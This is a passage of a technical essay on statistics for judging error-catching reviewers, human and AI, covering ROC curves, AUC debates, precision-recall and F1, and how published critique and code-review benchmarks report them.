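| 5s only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 and above | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 and above | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 and above | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Rater Y has a larger AUC than Rater X, 0.812 to 0.789. But their ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 22%, and below that rate Rater X catches more flawed papers. An editor who can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of sound papers would catch twice as many flawed papers with Rater X as with Rater Y.

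Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects ROC curves to cross often, because people mostly compare methods that perform about equally well. Hand cites a 1998 study in which Provost and colleagues compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found a dominant classifier for only one dataset. A classifier is any procedure that scores items and sorts them into two classes, so a reviewer who gives ratings counts as one. *The VOROS* (2024) reports that classifiers with better AUCs can do much worse on the total harm from their mistakes. Raters X and Y are an example. If 10% of documents are flawed and a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, Rater X can limit the harm to 225 units per 1,000 documents by flagging only the 5s. The minimum for Rater Y is 285 units, and flagging nothing would result in 300.

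When only low false-alarm rates are acceptable, researchers can measure the area under just that part of the curve. Up to a false-alarm rate of 15%, the partial area is 0.060 for Rater X and 0.040 for Rater Y. Dividing by 0.15 gives their average hit rates over that range, which are 40% and 27%. A reviewer who was guessing would average 7.5%.

Partial areas also suit critique studies because they don't change when a reviewer leaves the less suspicious documents unrated. Rater X's partial area up to 15% is 0.060 whether or not the documents below a 4 get a rating. But the limit has to be one that every reviewer's flags reach, and the experimenters should choose it before seeing the results, since moving it can change which reviewer ranks first. They will also need many more clean documents, because with 100 of them, only the 15 that looked most suspicious affect the partial area.

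### Hand's objection

Hand's main complaint applies even when curves don't cross. Choosing a criterion means deciding how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If nobody knows that yet, a sensible approach is to consider a range of possibilities and average the harm a reviewer would do at the best criterion for each. Hand showed that the AUC amounts to such an average, but over a different range of possibilities for each reviewer.

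The ratings of X and Y illustrate the problem. Rater X gave a 5 to 40 flawed documents and 5 clean ones, odds of 8 to 1. In a balanced set, flagging those documents is worthwhile unless a false alarm does more than 8 times as much harm as a miss. At the break-even ratio of 8, flagging the 5s and flagging nothing do equal harm. Every other rating has its own break-even ratio, and the AUC weights each ratio by the share of documents that received that rating.

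| Rating | Rater X: harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss | Weight | Rater Y: same ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 22.5% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 15% | 3 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% | 2.3 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 22.5% | 0.43 | 21.5% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.05 | 21% |

If the harms of a miss and a false alarm always add up to 1, the weighted average loss per document is 0.106 for Rater X and 0.094 for Rater Y. Doubling these and subtracting from 1 gives back the two AUCs, 0.789 and 0.812. In general, with π for the shares of flawed and clean items,

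$$L = 2\,\pi_{\text{flawed}}\,\pi_{\text{clean}}\,(1 - AUC)$$

Rater X's AUC therefore depends partly on how well X performs when a false alarm is 8 times as bad as a miss, and Rater Y's partly on how well Y performs when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand calls this incoherent because how much harm a mistake does depends on the problem, not on who is reviewing. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same distribution of harm ratios to every rater.

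Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from assuming everyone uses the best possible criterion, when in practice people often don't know where it is. If the user instead takes the score of a randomly chosen document as the criterion, and all cost proportions are equally likely, the expected loss is a linear function of the AUC, with the same distribution of costs for every reviewer. For a balanced set, it is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, on a scale where the two harms average 1. Even a perfect reviewer has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the randomly chosen criteria are bad. They note that nobody disputes the AUC as a measure of ranking.

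Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept this derivation but think its assumption is unrealistic because it makes flagging almost everything as likely as flagging almost nothing. Someone screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would never want to flag 90% of the population. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) criticizes their own default distribution too, calling the assumptions behind the H-measure arbitrary. *Threshold choice methods the missing link* is more conciliatory. It argues that each way of choosing a criterion leads to its own measure, and that setting the criterion by the share of items to be flagged leads to the AUC.

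The two sides now agree on the mathematics but still disagree about what people will do with the scores. The objection matters little if the aim is to find out whether a reviewer ranks flawed work above sound work, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos themselves call the AUC a coherent measure of separability. It matters much more if the aim is to choose a reviewer for a journal. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, allow that the AUC is coherent when an outside limit fixes the share of items to investigate, but only as an average over all possible shares. An editor who can recheck the most suspicious tenth of submissions should therefore compare hit rates at that share. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, see a use for such averaged measures when people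 must choose a method before they know the threshold.

### Whether AI confidence can support a curve

The curve's usefulness depends on the quality of the ratings, and several studies from 2026 suggest that language models' confidence carries real but limited information. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. It got 75.5% right. The AUC for stated confidence was 0.74, meaning that a random correct answer got higher stated confidence than a random wrong one about three times out of four. The AUC for the probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer was 0.76.

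The researchers then showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It rejected only 32% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, so it was using a very strict criterion for rejecting answers. Ratings are especially useful here because yes/no verdicts alone give only one point, near the left edge of the ROC plane. The model was far better at judging answers it hadn't written, with a d-prime of 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, versus 1.67 for its own.

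Some AUCs in this literature measure something other than error detection. Kumaran and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.986 for a statistical probe that reads the model's internal activations. This measures how well the probe predicts whether the model will endorse its answer, which the model often does even when the answer is wrong. Studies of AI judges often test whether a judge is more confident when its verdict is right than when it is wrong, which is different from testing whether it ranks flawed work above sound work. A judge that never made a mistake would have a perfect AUC for detecting errors, but its AUC for confidence would be undefined because there would be no wrong verdicts to compare with the right ones.

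*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measures confidence in this second way and marks some of its AUCs as uninterpretable because they rest on fewer than five correct or fewer than five incorrect verdicts. It also samples confident mistakes by a judge model called Jev Choice. On one set of tasks, the model's confidence in all 12 sampled mistakes was between 0.98 and 1.00. Three other language models made the same mistakes in 35 of 36 verdicts, when about 15 would be expected if their errors were independent. Averaging several AI judges' ratings may therefore do little to lower such errors in the ranking.

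Ties are another danger. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds that confidence separates right from wrong answers well across several families of models but is poorly calibrated and tends to bunch near zero or one. Poor calibration doesn't itself affect the AUC, but rounding the bunched scores does, because documents at 0.991 and 0.994 both become 0.99 and tie. In the restaurant experiment, a finer scale would have done little for the overseer whose confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

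These results concern answers to questions and verdicts on short items, and may not carry over to a model that reads a whole manuscript. Ratings would be valuable there. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, telling two models to verify the manuscript raised the share of 145 errors they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models may have read more carefully or complained more readily. A rating for every manuscript, flawed and clean, under both prompts would help show which, because only more careful reading should raise the curve.

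## Precision, recall and F1

Most critique benchmarks collect no ratings of whole documents, so they can't report an AUC, and many include no clean documents. Researchers who run them usually report precision, recall and F1, which require only a list of known errors and a verdict on each claim.

### Measures from document search

The terms come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. When someone searches a library for papers on a topic, recall is the share of the relevant papers that the system returns, and precision is the share of the returned papers that are relevant. In error detection, flawed documents take the place of relevant ones. Writing TP for hits, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

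$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = H$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{recall}}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

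F1 belongs to a family that C. J. van Rijsbergen's work on retrieval introduced in the 1970s, in which β sets the weight of recall relative to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

F2 gives more weight to recall and F0.5 gives more to precision. (For F0.5 the factor 1 + β² is 1.25. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, print it as 1.5, although their worked values are correct.)

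Precision, recall and F1 don't use correct rejections. This makes them suitable for evaluating search engines, which deserve little credit for leaving out millions of irrelevant pages. They also suit critiques, because nobody can count the false complaints a reviewer could have made about a paper but didn't.

Measuring precision still requires someone to judge every claim. The study by Litvak did not include that step, so it could measure recall but not precision. Treating every unmatched claim as false is a poor substitute. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which tests AI systems on finding limitations that a scientific paper doesn't state, examined 100 claims that matched nothing in the answer key and judged 67 valid or plausibly valid and 13 plainly incorrect. If 67% of a reviewer's unmatched claims were likewise valid, a measured precision of 20% would correspond to a real precision of about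 74%.

Neither precision nor recall means much alone. McAleese and colleagues note that longer critiques tend to raise recall. Conversely, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), on AI code review, points out that a developer can raise precision by deleting doubtful findings, and that the published figure doesn't show how many of those findings were real.

### Equal sensitivity, unequal F1

Combining precision and recall doesn't produce a sensitivity index. The next table gives the scores of the three reviewers from the running example, first with 100 flawed and 100 clean documents, then with 100 flawed and 900 clean. Each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

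| Reviewer | Precision, 100 clean | F1, 100 clean | Precision, 900 clean | F1, 900 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Lenient | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Careful | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Strict and Lenient have the same d-prime, but Lenient wins clearly on the balanced set and loses clearly on the other. To see why, let r be the number of clean documents per flawed one. Dividing the formula for F1 through by the number of flawed documents gives

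$$\text{precision} = \frac{H}{H + rF} \qquad\qquad F_1 = \frac{2H}{1 + H + rF}$$

Each additional clean document can produce a false alarm but not a hit. Lenient has the higher false-alarm rate, so its F1 falls more as r grows. The two reviewers have equal F1 when r is about 2, or when about a third of the documents are flawed.

A reader can use the same formulas to convert a published score to another prevalence if the study reports H and F. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* uses this relationship to predict how precision and F-beta change with prevalence, and remarks that the relationship does not seem to be well known.

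F1 also fails Swets's test for such indices. Setting F1 equal to k and solving for H gives

$$H = \frac{k}{2-k}\,(1 + rF)$$

Reviewers with the same F1 lie on a straight line. On the balanced set, the line through Strict's point, where F1 is 0.70, runs from a reviewer who catches 54% of flawed documents with no false alarms to one who catches all of them but also flags 85% of the clean ones.

A reviewer who flags everything without reading has a precision equal to the prevalence and a recall of 1. On a balanced set, their F1 is 0.67. On the same set, a reviewer with a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d-prime of about 1.5 but an F1 of only 0.60.

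Real systems can also score lower than this strategy. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether AI models detect a false premise in a user's request for recommendations. On 400 pairs of flawed and valid requests, 11 models together caught 49.45% of the false premises and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the valid requests. That gives a pooled F1 of 0.66, just below the score for objecting to every request.

F1 can also rise when sensitivity does not. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied an AI model that judges from photographs which buildings are unsafe after an earthquake. The model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. After Zhou altered its internal activations in a direction associated with fear, it flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings and, judging from the reported d-prime and c, 10 of the others.

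F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.75, while d-prime fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The fall in d-prime is uncertain because the first value depends on a correction for having no false alarms among only 28 buildings, but there is no sign that sensitivity rose as F1 did. If one building in ten had been unsafe and the hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, F1 would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.30.

### Precision-recall curves

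If reviewers give ratings, experimenters can calculate precision and recall at every criterion and plot one against the other to get a precision-recall curve. The next table gives the points for Rater X from the previous section, whose top rating of 5 meant "surely flawed". The last two columns show what would happen with nine times as many clean documents.

| Flagging | Recall | Precision | F1 | Precision, 900 clean | F1, 900 clean |
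|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5s only | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 4 and above | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 3 and above | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 2 and above | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The criterion that gives the best F1 moves from 3 on the balanced set to 5 on the set with a prevalence of 0.1. The precision-recall curve for a reviewer who guesses is a horizontal line at the prevalence, so it drops from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two sets. On an ROC plot, chance performance is the same diagonal at any prevalence.

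Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that the two plots contain the same information for a given set of documents, except where recall is zero. Each point on either plot corresponds to one table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. They also proved that if one reviewer's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in one plot, it does so in the other. This is because two reviewers with equal recall have the same number of hits, so the one with fewer false alarms has both the lower false-alarm rate and the higher precision.

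Points can be joined with straight lines on an ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot. In one example, there are 20 flawed items and 2,000 clean ones. One criterion gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, a precision of 0.50, and a lower criterion gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms, a precision of 0.25. Each extra hit between those points brings five extra false alarms, so at 7 hits there are 15 false alarms and precision is 0.32, not the 0.40 that a straight line would give. In a more extreme example, with one point at a recall of 0.02, straight lines give an area of 0.50 when the correct area is 0.031.

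When two reviewers' curves cross, one reviewer can have the larger ROC area and the other the larger precision-recall area. Davis and Goadrich construct an example in which the first curve has an ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the second has areas of 0.875 and 0.038. The first has the larger precision-recall area because it ranks over half of the flawed items very near the top.

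### Which curve suits rare errors

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall plots when one class is much rarer than the other. They simulated a classifier that catches 500 of 1,000 positive cases with a false-alarm rate of 16%. With 1,000 negative cases, it raises 160 false alarms, and about three quarters of its flags are correct. With 10,000 negative cases, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its flags are correct. The ROC point is the same in both cases, so a reader may not realise how many flags will be wrong.

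They also retested programs that search genomes for a certain kind of gene. On a set with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, the program with the best ROC area (0.886) had a precision-recall area of 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC area (0.772) but a higher precision-recall area (0.106).

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the broader claim that the precision-recall area is the better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. Their argument starts from a way of writing both areas. Set the criterion at the score of each flawed document in turn. Averaging over those criteria, with π for the prevalence,

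$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \text{mean}\,(F) \qquad\qquad \text{PR area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\text{mean}\!\left(\frac{F}{\text{share of all documents flagged}}\right)$$

The second formula divides each false-alarm rate by the share of documents flagged, which is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for more. Suppose the reviewer swaps a clean document with the flawed one ranked just below it. The ROC area rises by the same amount wherever the pair is, while the precision-recall area rises more if the pair is near the top.

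McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between precision-recall area and ROC area should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend precision-recall area when a false positive is much worse than a miss, as when picking a few molecules for expensive trials. They recommend ROC area when nobody knows how harmful each kind of mistake is, or when misses are the greater danger, as in cancer screening. They also show that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In simulations with two groups, at prevalences of 5% and 1%, the improvements went mainly to the 5% group. Results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

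A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim. The most commonly cited source was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the curve for such data but don't claim that the area under it is better.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that anyone who has to read the flags should see precision at a realistic prevalence. But the rarity of errors alone is no reason to prefer a different reviewer. If one reviewer's curve is above the other's everywhere, Davis and Goadrich's theorem implies that it stays above at any prevalence. If the curves cross, the better reviewer depends on how many flags people can check and how much harm a missed error would do.

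### When F1 is a reasonable choice

F1 has a good case when the documents in the study contain errors about as often as those in actual use, and when the main cost of a false alarm is the time someone spends reading it. Its denominator can be rewritten to show this:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{number of flags} + \text{number of errors}}$$

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 are flawed. Strict would send the editors 159 papers to check, including 60 flawed ones. Lenient would send 449, including 89 flawed ones. The editors would have to check 290 more papers to find 29 more flawed ones. They might well prefer Strict, which also has the higher F1 at this prevalence, even though the two reviewers are equally sensitive.

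OpenAI faces a similar choice with the automated code reviewer that Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. According to a second-hand summary, ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the company favoured precision over recall so that developers would keep trusting the tool. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments. That figure is a rough substitute for precision and does not account for the bugs that the tool missed.

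F1 does, however, determine how much reading time a catch is worth, and the amount depends on the current score. Adding a flag adds 1 to the denominator above and, if the flag is correct, 2 to the numerator. The flag therefore raises F1 on average only if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. For a reviewer with an F1 of 0.8, that means a chance above 40%. For a reviewer with an F1 of 0.2, the threshold is 10%, which allows up to nine false alarms per catch.

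This resembles Hand's complaint about the AUC, because the number of false alarms accepted for each extra catch should depend on the editors, not the reviewer. Changing β helps only partly, because the threshold becomes F-beta divided by 1 + β², which still changes with the score. If the editors know how many false alarms they would accept for one more catch, they can weight misses and false alarms accordingly and add them up.

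### Different statistics with the same name

Some papers use "F1" for a statistic that doesn't involve precision. The best known example is Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The AI model must name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its "F1" is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones:

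$$F_1^{\text{ProcessBench}} = \frac{2\,H^{*}(1-F)}{H^{*} + (1-F)}$$

H* is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the right step, so a model that rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step gets no credit. The formula uses only rates within each group, so the score doesn't depend on the share of flawed solutions, which ranges from 52% in the easiest of the four subsets to 76% in the hardest. Rejecting every solution in the hardest subset would score 0.86 under ordinary F1, ignoring the location of the error, but it scores 0 under this version because accuracy on correct solutions is 0.

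If location is ignored, Strict and Lenient both have an F1 of 0.72, and Careful has 0.84. But this F1 isn't a sensitivity index either, because reviewers with the same d-prime can get different scores. The very strict reviewer, who catches 20% of flawed documents and flags 1% of clean ones, has the same d-prime as Strict but an F1 of 0.33.

The criterion may also explain some of the published differences. Two of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested give each step a numerical score, and the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the easiest subset. One of these models scored 70.8 there and 21.0 on the hardest subset, and some of that drop may come from a cut-off that didn't suit harder problems.

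In December 2024 the best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 87.9 over the four subsets. Researchers still use this statistic and call it F1, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), but it isn't comparable with an F1 calculated from precision.

Averaging is a second source of confusion. Suppose a reviewer finds the only error in one paper and makes no false claims about it, for an F1 of 1. In another paper, the reviewer finds one of nine errors and makes four false claims, for an F1 of 0.14. The mean of the two scores is 0.57. Pooling the counts gives 2 hits, 4 false claims and 8 misses, for an F1 of 0.25. The mean gives each paper equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to papers with many errors or claims.

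Averaging also requires a rule for clean documents, where recall is undefined because there are no errors to find. One option is to score an empty critique as 1 and any other as 0, but then a benchmark with mostly clean documents mainly measures how often the reviewer reports no errors. Another is to leave clean documents out, but then false alarms on them don't affect the score.

### What current benchmarks report

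*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a code-review benchmark of 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from popular Python projects. Half needed changes, an average of 1.9 each, and half were clean. An AI judge splits each review into separate claims and checks which of the known issues they identify. Its verdicts on hits agreed closely with human experts' verdicts. Any claim about a clean pull request counts as false.

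The F1 scores are low. GPT-5 scored 20.9%, and the best result, 23.8%, came from a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro merged five of its own reviews into one. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.4%. Its published breakdown implies about 1.34 claims per flawed pull request and 1.30 per clean one, so the number of claims hardly indicates whether a pull request is flawed. The single-review F1 would have been about 27% without the clean pull requests, and about 6% if one pull request in ten had been flawed.

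Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, report much higher scores on MCR-Bench, which has 2,269 tasks averaging 2.37 defects each. The tasks come from pull requests in which programmers revised their code after a reviewer's comments, and the model receives the earlier discussion. Another AI judge decides whether a comment identifies a known defect. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a precision of 0.579, a recall of 0.630 and an F1 of 0.551.

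The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.603, so MCR-Bench's F1 of 0.551 is probably an average over tasks. MCR-Bench also has no separate set of clean pull requests. For both reasons, its F1 isn't comparable with the 0.194 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on SWR-Bench. How the score would change at a lower prevalence depends on how often the model comments on clean code, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

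*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 100 small programs with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs. A finding counted as a match if it named the right file, a compatible type of problem and a place within five lines of the bug. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the unclear cases. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The real changes were much longer, but problems with the answer key may also have lowered the score. Kumar and colleagues extracted the key automatically from the lines that each fix altered, which included formatting and unrelated tidying.

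Every sample contained a bug, so adding clean code could only lower the pooled F1 or leave it unchanged. Without clean code, it is also hard to interpret Kumar and colleagues' main finding, that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beats the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a separate benchmark of 50 pull requests with 136 known issues, Haiku found 56 issues and made 116 unmatched comments, for an F1 of 36.4%, while Sonnet found 30 and made 55, for an F1 of 27.1%. Haiku may detect bugs better, or it may just comment more readily. Of its 87 additional comments, 26 were hits, and a 30% hit rate is more than enough to raise an F1 of 27%. In the main experiment, Sonnet scored higher when the team gave more weight to severe bugs.

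*GUITAR-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents look for planted defects in apps, has a clearer comparison. Claude Opus submitted 237 reports in the Claude Code software and 383 in a simpler setup, but its recall and precision were both higher in Claude Code, so more frequent reporting can't explain the difference.

The effect of prevalence is easy to calculate when a study reports H and F. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested an AI model's ability to audit scientific datasets with errors planted in 15% of the entries. The model caught 72% of the errors and flagged 2.5% of the clean entries, which gives an F1 of 0.77. The next table converts this result and two earlier ones to lower prevalences, assuming that each reviewer's H and F stay the same.

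| Task | Prevalence in study | F1 in study | F1 at 10% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing scientific data | 15% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Spotting false premises | 50% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Reviewing pull requests (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 50% | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Flagging everything | 50% | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The data auditor beats the premise checkers when one item in ten is flawed and loses to them when one in a hundred is. Its hit rate is higher, but so is its false-alarm rate. (The tasks differ, so this is not a ranking of the models.)

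Paper-error benchmarks often do not report F1. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) measures whether models can identify and locate errors inserted into published papers, where each error undermines a central claim. It contains 713 pairs of a paper and an error. The measure is a form of recall, which is not enough to calculate F1. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models notice corrupted citations in legal documents, and reports recall on the corrupted citations and the false-alarm rate on valid ones. On the hardest corruptions in court opinions, recall ranged from 36.5% to 60.6%, and higher recall came with more false alarms. A law firm can calculate precision or F1 from the recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of its own citations it expects to be wrong.

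## Which assumptions fail when reviewers write free critiques

D-prime, A-prime and AUC assume a fixed number of chances to raise a false alarm, one answer per item and a single kind of evidence. Someone checking the citations in a legal brief has a fixed number of chances to raise a false alarm, but a referee writing comments on a scientific paper does not. F1 assumes less, but it still depends on rules for counting claims and matching them to errors. Free critiques often violate these and other assumptions, sometimes badly enough to reverse a ranking.

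### Counting the chances for a false alarm

Suppose 100 documents contain one planted error each and another 100 are clean. A reviewer catches 60 of the errors and makes 20 false claims, each in a different clean document. The hit rate is 0.60, but the false-alarm rate depends on what counts as a chance to raise a false alarm. The reviewer could have complained about any sentence or line in the clean documents. The rate is 0.20 if each clean document counts as one chance, 0.01 if each of their 2,000 sentences does, and 0.004 if each of their 5,000 printed lines does.

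| Unit | Chances | F | d′ | c | A′ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 100 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sentence | 2,000 | 0.01 | 2.58 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Line | 5,000 | 0.004 | 2.91 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The critiques are the same in every row. D-prime more than doubles as the units get smaller, and it would keep rising with even smaller units. A-prime levels off because its formula approaches 0.75 + H/4 as F approaches zero. An AUC would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 if all units without a complaint were treated as tied. F1 stays at 0.67 because it doesn't use correct rejections.

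Using the same unit for every reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a second reviewer catches 75 errors and makes 40 false claims, again in different clean documents:

| Reviewer | Caught | False claims | d′ by document | d′ by sentence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 2.58 | 0.67 |
| Second | 75 | 40 | 0.93 | 2.73 | 0.70 |

The first reviewer has a higher d-prime than the second when the unit is a document but a lower one when it is a sentence, because false alarms reduce d-prime less when the unit is smaller. The second reviewer's 15 extra catches add 0.42 to d-prime in both cases, but the 20 extra false claims subtract 0.59 when the unit is a document and only 0.27 when it is a sentence.

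The office-chair study *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement* (2026) shows how the amount of text people read can affect a published result. Participants corrected altered words in a story, and the researchers treated every word as a trial. The criterion measure c averaged 1.69 when people worked on one screen and 1.60 when they worked across several devices, which the researchers took to mean that people were stricter on one screen. But people also read more on one screen, about 1,800 words compared with 1,400. Because of the log-linear correction alone, someone who corrected half of the altered words and never changed a correct one would get a c of 1.73 for the longer text and 1.69 for the shorter one. This gap is over a third of the reported difference.

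Researchers who analyse images face the same problem. *Image processing for identification and quantification of filamentous bacteria* rejects a false-positive rate calculated over every background pixel because it would be misleadingly low. Radiologists often plot the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit, as *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* explains.

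### Several claims about one document

Each claim in a critique is another chance to hit the planted error. Xi and colleagues let AI models return up to ten suspicious excerpts per paper, in order of importance, and counted a hit if any of them contained the error. GPT 5 found 19.2% of the errors with its top three excerpts and 39.1% with its top ten. DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4 both found 16.3% with three excerpts, but with ten, DeepSeek found 35.2% and Grok found 23.4%. Because the benchmark has no clean papers, it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek is better at detecting errors or just gains more from a longer list.

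Giving a reviewer more chances to find an error can also produce more false alarms, which the hit rate alone does not show. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read the same pieces of scientific code eight times, and counted a piece as flagged if any reading raised an objection serious enough to block it. A single reading flagged 61.7% of the defective code and 19.8% of the correct code, for a d-prime of 1.15. Eight readings together flagged 72.8% and 36.0%, for a d-prime of 0.97. The uncertainty is large enough that sensitivity may not have fallen, but there is no sign that the seven extra readings raised it.

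Two claims can also describe the same error, so the number of correct claims used for precision can differ from the number of detected errors used for recall. Suppose a paper contains ten planted errors and a reviewer makes ten claims. Six claims are correct, but they cover only four errors because the reviewer describes two of them twice. The other four claims are false, so precision is 6/10 and recall is 4/10.

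| Counting rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for precision, errors for recall | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Claims for both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One credit per error, repeats count as false | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, sorts comments into categories and then uses the total number of "bug hits" to calculate both precision and recall. Taken literally, this means that a reviewer who described a program's only bug twice would have a recall of 200%. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting a known bug as found if at least one comment identifies it.

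### Claims that come in clusters

Claims about the same document are rarely independent. A referee who misunderstands a method may make four false claims about it, and one who recalculates a table may find three errors in it. If the 20 false claims in the first example were all in two clean documents, the false-alarm rate by document would be 0.02 instead of 0.20, and d-prime 2.31 instead of 1.10. The count by sentence and F1 would not change. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, a brain-imaging study, reports both the share of healthy people with any false mark and the average number of false marks per person.

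Clustering also makes every index less precise than it looks. If each document contains m errors and the correlation between catches in the same document is ρ, the variance of the hit rate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 100 errors are spread evenly across 20 papers, and the correlation in detection between errors in the same paper (ρ) is 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 errors carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error of a 60% hit rate rises from 4.9 to 7.3 percentage points. An analyst who ignores this correlation will find too many significant differences, whichever index is used.

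Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and had AI models review them under ten conditions, with three runs of each. In one condition, the three runs were recorded as catching 56, 37 and 29 of the errors, although the model and specified prompt were the same. If every catch had been independent and equally likely, the standard deviation between runs would have been about five errors, so something probably affected whole runs at once. The cause may be a fault in the records, which Song could not check against the model's raw output. Song's tests compare averages for the 30 documents instead of treating the 90 reviews per condition as independent. This accounts for dependence between errors in the same document, but not between reviews in the same run.

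*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* groups its data by the 145 errors, although these were in only 55 manuscripts. This grouping accounts for repeated reviews of the same error, but not for the possibility that a model reads one manuscript carefully and catches all the errors in it.

### Searching, stopping and writing

In signal detection theory, a reviewer gets some evidence about every item and compares it with a criterion. Someone writing a critique first has to decide where to look and when to stop, and then whether a problem is worth mentioning. The hit rate is a product of three probabilities:

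$$H = P(\text{looks}) \times P(\text{recognises} \mid \text{looks}) \times P(\text{writes} \mid \text{recognises})$$

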